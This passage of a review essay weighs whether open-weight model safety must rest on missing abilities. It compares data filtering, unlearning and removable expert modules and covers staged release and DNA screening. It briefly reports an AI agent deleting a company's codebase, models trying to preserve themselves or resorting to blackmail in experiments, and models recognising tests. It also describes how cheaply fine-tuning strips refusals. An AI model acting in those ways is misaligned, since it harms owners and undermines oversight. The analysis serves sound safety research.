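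Filtering's advantage over unlearning under hostile training varied much more between studies. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, an attacker needed 1.5 times as many tokens to restore medical ability after document filtering as after unlearning, and 13 times as many when single tokens were hidden instead. Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia, and recovery took 13 million tokens after unlearning and 85 to 92 million after filtering, about seven times as many. O'Brien and colleagues reported a gap of more than ten times. The studies used different subjects, filters and measures of recovery, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but the advantage of ordinary document filtering may be modest for a subject as broad as medicine.

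Size could also work against filtering. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less hostile training, as a share of pretraining, to recover, although the decline was slower for filtered models than for unlearned ones. Mohri and Duchi (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied filters that select good-quality text and found that sufficiently large models learn useful things even from very noisy data. They were not studying safety, but their finding suggests that the hazardous documents a filter misses might teach a large model more than a small one. A developer can use a stricter filter, but it would delete more harmless text. Nobody has published a comparison on models of hundreds of billions of weights, where a second training run without the suspect text would be extremely expensive.

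### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filtering also forces a developer to choose between preventing misuse and supporting legitimate research, since a model that never learned virology can't help vaccine researchers. Several groups have tried to keep dangerous knowledge in a part of the network that the developer can cut out before publishing the weights.

Shilov and colleagues set aside some of the network's units for biology. Training on biology articles could change only those units. For certain other articles, they switched the units off, so the rest of the network had to work without them. Deleting the units after training removed most of the model's knowledge of biology. The model was then about as hard to retrain as one trained on filtered data, needing 92 million tokens. The method slowed general learning by about 6%.

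Roland and colleagues applied a similar idea to text on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and to a rare family of programming languages that stood in for a company's private code. They gave each subject its own small module alongside the main network, so one training run could produce a model with any combination of the subjects. Filtering would have needed a new run for each combination. When only half the relevant documents were labelled, the compute ratio on the subjects to be removed was 0.85 with filtering and 0.60 with the modules. Once a module has begun to specialise, unlabelled text on its subject seems to change mainly that module, so classifier errors do less harm.

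Both methods require a developer to train a model from scratch, but Jin and colleagues started with finished mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model has many small sub-networks called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. They added eight new experts to every layer and continued training, so that hazardous text changed only the new experts and general text changed only the old ones. They then deleted the new experts and used a light round of RMU to reduce the hazardous knowledge that remained. The table shows scores on the biology test at each stage.

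| Model | Original | New experts deleted | After clean-up | After ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 62.9% | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 64.3% | 29.6% | 64.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 70.2% | 33.6% | 55.7% |

In the first two models, the ordinary fine-tuning returned the score to almost exactly its level before the clean-up. This suggests that deletion permanently removed some knowledge, and that the clean-up mostly hid the rest. Gemma kept more of the benefit, so the pattern doesn't hold for every model.

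Jin and colleagues report better figures as their main result, with final scores of 42.8%, 55.0% and 41.3%. They obtained these by fine-tuning the model with the new experts still attached, then deleting the experts before release. That helps a developer finish post-training without restoring the knowledge. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have the deleted experts, so the last column of the table is a closer guide to what would happen if they fine-tuned it. The fine-tuning in these experiments used only harmless data, and deliberate training on hazardous text would presumably recover more.

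### Why filtering works for facts and not for manners

Casper and colleagues noted that filtering works less well against toxic text. Two 2025 studies, one by Maini and colleagues, found that models trained on data cleaned of toxic and harmful content were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving, even after safety training. Both groups suggested that a model has to understand bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues ran fine-tuning attacks on some of the Maini group's models and found that the filtered ones were not consistently more resistant.

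O'Brien and colleagues propose that the explanation holds for propensities but not for precise knowledge. A model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime from novels, news and millions of conversations, and filtering can't remove all of that without ruining the model. This hypothesis fits the results, but the researchers have not tested it directly.

A related worry was that a model without dangerous knowledge might be unable to refuse dangerous questions because it wouldn't recognise them. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained with medical tokens hidden refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered one, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones.

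Their explanation is that the model only has to detect that a question contains unfamiliar material. This doesn't work for toxicity, because the model has already seen all the words in other contexts. However, filtering makes a model worse at fine distinctions. Filtered models could tell medicine from other subjects, but they were worse than the unfiltered model at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer would therefore have trouble teaching a filtered model to refuse questions about one and discuss the other.

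### Cybersecurity

Virology is a good candidate for filtering because most people never need it, and a model without it can still write letters, translate and program. Filtering it out mainly weakens the model in neighbouring subjects. In Jin and colleagues' biology experiments, ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the questions on a general knowledge test but accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop in the score.

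For cybersecurity, the neighbouring subject is programming, one of the main uses of language models. To find a flaw in a program, an attacker has to understand what the code does, notice where it fails and test the idea, just as a programmer does when fixing bugs. If a developer deleted write-ups of famous attacks from the training data, the model would know less about particular attacks and tools but would keep most of the skill needed to find new flaws. Deleting enough code to remove that skill would leave a model that few programmers would want. Roland and colleagues argue more generally that, whatever the method, clean separation may be impossible when the abilities to be removed overlap heavily with the ones to be kept.

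An attacker may also be able to rebuild this kind of skill without expert documents. A model can practise on software and learn from whether the program breaks, whereas checking an idea in virology takes a laboratory. The cost of specialist data, which protected the filtered biology models, might therefore give little protection here. Practice does not guarantee improvement, since gpt-oss's scores barely moved when OpenAI trained it on hacking puzzles, but that model had not lost any skill that practice could restore.

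The experiments on cybersecurity provide only limited evidence against this argument. Jin and colleagues lowered the Qwen model's score on cybersecurity questions from 57.6% to 28.2%, close to guessing, with a loss of less than two points in general knowledge. But the questions were multiple-choice and tested what the model knew, not whether it could break into anything. The general tests covered school mathematics, science and common sense but not programming, so they would probably have missed any damage to the models' programming ability. Gemma did show one sign of wider damage. Its mathematics score fell from 71.4% to 53.6% after the removal, although ordinary fine-tuning brought it back to about 70%.

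Roland and colleagues trained their cybersecurity module only on research papers, while the main network trained on general code throughout. They measured how well the model predicted such papers after the module was removed, which again tests its knowledge. Researchers would have to have filtered and unfiltered models attack and repair the same real software to find out whether leaving text out of training can make a model worse at hacking without making it worse at programming.

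## Must open-weight safety rest on missing abilities?

The case for resting the safety of open-weight models on missing abilities has five premises: anyone who holds a model's weights can change them, refusal is easy to remove, no known training makes refusal durable, dangerous abilities survive its removal, and abilities a model never learned stay absent. The evidence supports some of these much better than others. The conclusion also depends on unstated assumptions about who the attackers are, which safeguards count and how much harm a release adds.

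### How well the premises hold up

It takes only one capable person to remove a model's safeguards and share the copy, although most people who hold the weights could not change them in practice. The largest models need hardware that few people own, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards. A developer might try to keep control by encrypting the weights, but encryption is far from ready. Casper and colleagues report that current frameworks for homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data it cannot read, can handle only models with tens of millions of weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has more than a thousand times as many. Even if the method worked at that size, Casper and colleagues would not call the result open-weight, because users could not run the full model on their own.

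The evidence that refusal can be removed cheaply has two weaknesses. Most experiments count how often a model complies, which is a poor measure of the quality of its answers, so removing refusal may also make models less capable. There are also few public results for models above about 70 billion weights. The 2026 tests on 21 models partly address the first weakness, because they made every model highly compliant without badly damaging its general knowledge. OpenAI did the same with gpt-oss-120b, although it has far more money and expertise than most attackers. The claim that refusal can be removed cheaply from the very largest models is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

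No training method known in 2026 makes refusal durable, though a better one could. Developers have claimed resistance to thousands of training steps, but independent testers have so far confirmed several hundred at most. Tse and colleagues add that the tests can make safeguards look more durable than they are, so estimates of the remaining risk should carry wider uncertainty for an open-weight model than for one behind an API. If someone invents durable refusal in 2028, it will protect models released after that, but refusal will still be as easy to remove from models published in 2026 as it is now. A developer about to publish therefore has to judge safety by the methods that exist.

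Removing refusal leaves most of a model's ability in place, so the better objection to the fourth premise is that this ability may not be dangerous. In the randomised laboratory trial, novices with language models were no more likely to complete the core tasks than novices with the internet, and OpenAI judged that even its fine-tuned gpt-oss stayed below its High level in biology. These results are somewhat reassuring about the models of 2025, but the premise applies to whatever ability a model has, and models are improving. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, reports that AI systems have outperformed PhD-level experts on some benchmarks relevant to biological and chemical misuse (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Success on benchmarks may not carry over to the laboratory, so it remains unclear at what point the surviving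 ability becomes dangerous.

The weakest premise is that a model that never learned an ability will continue to lack it. A user can supply the missing documents in a prompt or train the model on them. The model might also work out some of what is missing from harmless material. Casper and colleagues say it is still an open question whether models can do this and how much harmless data it would take. The most direct experiments on filtering used models with about 7 billion weights or fewer.

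No safeguard in the weights is permanent, but the evidence suggests that missing knowledge is harder to restore than refusal is to remove. Someone who strips refusal needs a few examples of compliance, whereas someone who restores knowledge needs expensive specialist documents or must already have the knowledge.

### Does the conclusion follow?

If all five premises hold, refusal cannot protect against a determined person, and missing ability is the only safeguard in the weights that such a person cannot easily undo. Concluding that safety must rest on missing ability also requires assuming that only safeguards in the weights count.

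The premises also don't show that a safe open-weight release is always possible. If a developer cannot remove the dangerous ability without ruining the model, the premises give it a reason to keep the weights private.

"Rest on" is also ambiguous. On a strong reading, only missing abilities contribute to safety, which is too much to claim. On a weaker reading, a developer should publish a model only if what it can do would be tolerable with its refusals removed. OpenAI used roughly this test when it decided to publish gpt-oss. The weaker reading is more plausible, but even it depends on some assumptions.

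### The determined modifier

The argument is about safety against someone willing to tamper with the model. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse a model into four groups. Ordinary users leave the weights alone and rely on published tricks and ready-made tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine, professional teams can do more extensive engineering, and a few actors have money and computing comparable to the model developer's own. The model refuses all four groups until someone modifies it, and most people never will.

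People who don't remove a model's refusals themselves can download a copy that someone else has stripped, so refusals do little to stop anyone who goes looking. They may still stop some people who don't plan ahead. Someone who asks a chatbot for help in a moment of anger may take the refusal as final and never search for another model. Nobody knows how many people give up at that point.

How much this matters depends on the harm. An engineered pandemic takes only one success, so the most capable attacker largely determines the risk. The harm from harassment and petty fraud adds up across many ordinary users, so a safeguard that stops most of those users is worth having even if some get round it. Leaving knowledge out of the model would do little to prevent these harms, so refusal, though weak, remains the main safeguard against them that a developer can put in the weights.

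### Safeguards outside the weights

The simplest safeguard outside the weights is to withhold them, or to release them in stages. The framework by Tse and colleagues describes several intermediate options, such as giving access to vetted researchers, allowing downloads only for approved users, or offering the model through an API while the developer decides whether to release the weights. Their example is Z.AI's GLM-5.3. Citing the risk of misuse, Z.AI first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI co-wrote the framework, so this is not an independent account of how well the process worked.

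Staged release gives a developer time to notice unexpected uses and defenders time to prepare, but it stops protecting anyone once the weights are out. Restricted downloads have a similar weakness, because one approved user can make the model public by leaking the file.

Casper and colleagues discuss split deployment, in which the user's computer runs some of the model's layers and the developer's server runs the rest, so nobody outside the company holds the full model. This is slow because the two machines have to exchange data for every word or piece of a word the model writes. In small models, attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden portion from the way the rest behaves. How much harder this gets for large models, or when more layers stay hidden, is not well understood.

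Rules for hosting companies would apply later. Some hosts distribute model files, and others run models on their own machines for paying customers. A site that distributes files can ban stripped copies, but Tse and colleagues note that restrictions on an original model don't reliably carry over when someone uploads an altered version. Checking uploads is also hard. Casper and colleagues say that current methods would need millions of pairwise comparisons to work out which models on a site like Hugging Face descend from which. Developers can embed a hidden mark in the weights to make copies traceable, but fine-tuning the model or merging it with another may erase the mark.

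Companies that run models for customers can verify who the customers are, filter requests and close accounts. Most users of the largest open-weight models will probably depend on such companies, so regulating them could restore some of the control that a developer gives up by publishing the weights. The rules would not bind a criminal group with its own data centre, or a service in a country that ignores them.

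Other safeguards don't involve AI models. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence may have to order pieces of synthetic DNA from a company. Before making them, the company can compare the order with known dangerous sequences and check who the buyer is. This screening works the same way whether the buyer got instructions from a stripped model, a textbook or a colleague. It only covers attacks that need ordered DNA, and only orders placed with companies that screen. Bengio and colleagues want screening extended worldwide, because a buyer refused by one company could otherwise try another.

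The International AI Safety Report groups such defences by whether they prevent a shock, keep essential services going during it, help people recover, or reduce vulnerability afterwards. Defences against biological threats include disease surveillance and vaccine stockpiles. Defences against cyberattacks include extra login checks, networks divided so that an intruder cannot reach everything, and offline backups. There is little concrete evidence of how well any of these work against harms involving AI. Spending has been uneven. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include resilience to AI, while the UK AI Security Institute's grants for protecting public systems total up to £4 million.

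A developer can stage its own release, but it cannot make every DNA company screen orders or every hospital keep backups, so it has to judge a model against the defences that exist when it publishes. In Tse and colleagues' framework, the same model can be acceptable or unacceptable depending on how much harm society could absorb at the time. They don't say which society should count. Downloaded weights cross borders easily, so for a harm that also crosses borders, such as an epidemic, the places with the weakest defences may matter most.

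### Is the harm new?

The argument takes for granted that publishing a model with dangerous ability makes the world more dangerous. People who defend a release often reply that would-be attackers can already get the same help from other models, books or search engines, so the marginal risk is small. A simple formula shows what they would have to establish:

$$\Delta = N\,(p_1-p_0)\,(1-s)$$

$N$ is the number of serious attempts to cause some harm, $p_0$ is the chance that an attempt would succeed with what people can already get, and $p_1$ is the chance with the new model. Outside defences stop a share $s$ of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. The expected number of extra successes is $\Delta$. The table uses invented numbers, with 1,000 attempts in every row.

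| Situation | $p_0$ | $p_1$ | $s$ | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable model, no outside defences | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0 | 2 |
| Capable model, defences stop 90% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Most dangerous knowledge missing, no outside defences | 0.1% | 0.12% | 0 | 0.2 |
| Most knowledge missing, defences stop 90% | 0.1% | 0.12% | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| Capable model, an equal one already public | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0 | 0 |

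In this calculation, good defences and missing knowledge reduce the extra harm by the same amount, so either can substitute for the other. Using both reduces it a hundredfold, which is the argument for layers of protection. The result depends on the layers failing independently and on $N$ staying constant, but a model that encourages people to attempt an attack would also raise $N$.

The marginal-risk argument is most persuasive, and also most troubling, in the last row. The new release adds nothing, yet the expected number of successes is 3, compared with 1 before the earlier model came out. Once someone else has released a comparable model, any developer can truthfully say that its own release changes little, so the least careful developer effectively sets the standard for the rest. Small increases also compound. If ten successive releases each raise a risk by 10%, the risk grows to about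 2.6 times its original level, although no single release looks decisive. The International AI Safety Report and Tse and colleagues both warn about this. Tse and colleagues also recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend.

Even if a closed model knows as much as an open one, it isn't an equivalent source of help to use as a baseline, because its provider can watch for abuse and cut off accounts. The International AI Safety Report points out that attackers may also use an open model to find weaknesses that similar closed models share, so an open release can add to the risk from closed models.

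There is little evidence to settle the matter in general. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones, and Tse and colleagues complain that most evaluations don't systematically compare a model with existing alternatives. A developer with good evidence of low marginal risk may have a reason to publish a model that still has a dangerous ability. That evidence would show that withholding the model does little good, but it wouldn't show that the model is safe.

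### A biology model that can search the web

An open-weight model trained without any dangerous biology may still be able to search the web. If a user removes its refusals and asks how to alter a virus, it can look for papers and read them. O'Brien's filtered models made good use of passages that a user supplied, so the missing knowledge may return in a single conversation.

For a real project, though, the model would also have to know what to search for, choose between methods that disagree and work out why an experiment failed. Casper and colleagues observe that human experts find answers online more effectively than other people do. They suspect that the same is true of language models, but know of no direct test in large ones. Some laboratory knowledge is also rarely written down, so a search would not find it. But a model that reasons well could read a textbook before it starts, so missing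 knowledge would presumably matter less as models improve.

A developer could measure what filtering achieves by removing refusal from a filtered and an unfiltered version of a model, giving both search tools, and comparing them on long practical tasks. If the filtered version did almost as well, filtering would offer little protection. Casper and colleagues regard safeguards that withstand both tampering and outside information as an unsolved problem. The conclusion that safety must rest on missing abilities still holds in a weaker form, in which the model and its tools together must lack the relevant ability. If those tools include the whole web, safety may have to depend more on screening DNA orders.

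### A coding model that attacks and defends

It may not be possible to keep a model safe by ensuring it can't find software flaws, because that skill is so closely tied to ordinary programming. Casper and colleagues list such entangled abilities as an unsolved problem for filtering. Bengio and colleagues report that new AI capabilities have raised the number of real flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. These discoveries help attackers or defenders, depending on who makes them first.

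A developer that followed this conclusion would have to publish a model that is bad at programming or publish nothing. Refusal wouldn't solve the problem, since Kimi K3's safety training didn't stop it from trying to write attack code. If the developer publishes a capable model, safety depends on whether people repair software faster than attackers can exploit it. A staged release can help. Suppose defenders get the model 30 days early and use it to find flaws, and repairs take 90 days to reach most users. Attackers then have 60 days to find the same flaws with the same model. A sensible head start therefore depends on how long repairs take, and some old systems will never get them.

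Publishing model weights could still help defenders more than attackers. Tse and colleagues argue that open weights let defenders adapt a model and run it on their own systems, so they can respond faster and depend less on a few companies. The International AI Safety Report mentions Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit a software flaw in 2025. But it concludes that the balance between attack and defence is uncertain and that tools made for defence can also help attackers.

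### An agent that misbehaves without any misuse

Bengio and colleagues recount that in July 2025 an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase. An agent is a model that can act as well as write, for instance by running commands. Leaving dangerous subjects such as virology out of this agent's training would not have prevented the deletion, because it required only the ability to delete files, which any useful coding agent needs.

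Safety in such a case depends on the agent's disposition, or how it tends to behave when instructions are unclear or a shortcut is available. Bengio and colleagues also describe controlled experiments in which models tried to preserve themselves or resorted to blackmail. The premises about removing refusal hardly apply, because the owner wants the agent to behave well and has no reason to remove its refusals. Careful post-training may therefore protect an owner even though it would not stop an attacker. The main threat to that protection is accidental, since ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safety training, but modest tamper resistance could be enough to prevent that.

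Good behaviour in conversation is not enough to show that a model has a good disposition. Agents often comply with harmful requests more readily than the same models do as chatbots, according to Bengio and colleagues, and models can now often tell when they are being tested. The owner can add another protection by sandboxing the agent, confining it to a restricted environment where it cannot reach anything important. A sandboxed agent also lacks abilities, but because the owner withholds permissions each time it runs, not because of the developer's choice of training data.

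Tse and colleagues leave loss of control over AI systems out of their framework because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. They do list a related problem under accidents, that a fix for a faulty open-weight model reaches only the users who install it. The original conclusion covers only deliberate misuse, so misbehaving agents don't refute it. But a developer that put all its effort into removing knowledge from its models would be unprepared for misbehaving agents.

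### Who holds what

Most researchers and official bodies that have taken a position on open-weight models want several safeguards at once. None of the main documents relies on missing abilities alone, though several rank them as the strongest protection a developer can build into the weights.

| Position | Missing ability | What else it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | Promising, especially for whole scientific fields | Tamper resistance, worst-case testing, staged release, tracing of copies |
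| Bengio and colleagues | Filtering is the safeguard hardest to strip out | Worst-case testing, tracing, stronger defences in society |
| Tse and colleagues | Filtering is among the most durable defences but incomplete | Release by risk level, hosting platforms, documentation |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | One of several measures | Marginal-risk assessment, outside audits, stronger defences in society |
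| EU rules | Not named as a requirement | Testing, incident reporting, cybersecurity |

Casper and colleagues describe their methods as individually imperfect but useful in combination. They say some models might enable serious misuse if published, some might concentrate power if kept private, and others might be risky either way. Bengio and colleagues make the same point but put more emphasis on society's defences, arguing that prevention alone cannot be relied on once weights are public.

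Tse and colleagues reject reliance on filtering alone, but their release rules come close to the weaker reading of the conclusion. They sort models into three zones, and a model qualifies for full release only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original and likely modified versions, including copies without refusals. Models in the middle zone get a restricted or staged release, and the developer suspends the release of any model that crosses a red line, such as a dangerous level of help with biological weapons. Because open release removes many other controls, Tse and colleagues also want an open-weight model to count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

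The International AI Safety Report is more descriptive. It says developers should test what people could do with a model after removing its protections, and it presents marginal risk as one approach to the decision. It says that even for weaker models, the decision depends on how much risk the decision-makers will tolerate.

The EU's rules regulate the developer's conduct and don't specify what a model must be unable to do. According to Tse and colleagues' summary of the EU AI Act's Code of Practice, developers of openly licensed models that pose systemic risk have to evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Anyone who changes a model significantly enough becomes responsible for it as its provider. The International AI Safety Report describes the code as non-binding, and a criminal who removes a model's refusal is unlikely to take up a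 provider's duties. Tse and colleagues also report that China's cybersecurity standards committee wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users about risks and state prohibited uses.

Some supporters of open release take its risks seriously. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the developer Thinking Machines calls safe open-weight models public goods because they spread AI development and safety research among many people. It also accepts that misuse is a real danger and that release is irreversible. It proposes safety testing, staged releases, support for defenders, and research into whether dangerous abilities can be separated from general intelligence. Thinking Machines therefore treats missing abilities as a research goal within a larger set of protections.

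Others argue from ownership. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports that some of Silicon Valley's biggest companies signed an open letter supporting open weights. The post explains the appeal by saying that users can only own an AI if its weights are open, since a company can restrict or change anything it only lets people use. It also accepts that open release removes gatekeeping and helps criminals. The ownership argument is about how much risk is worth accepting, so evidence about how durable refusal is cannot settle it.

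Some proposals would replace the choice between open and closed release with several levels of access. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls for a tiered approach and criticises treating openness as a goal in itself when nobody has established how to release a model safely. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* likewise favours stricter conditions for more advanced systems, and suggests that some weights might eventually be available only to verified users.

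Developers report doing much less than most of these positions call for. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight models released in 2025, each from a different organisation. Six developers mentioned selecting training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. Some of the six described doing this for later stages of training, which would do less to keep knowledge out of the model. Only OpenAI reported testing its model, gpt-oss, under tampering. None mentioned tamper-resistant training or a staged release. Developers may have done more than they wrote down, but outsiders would have no way to check.
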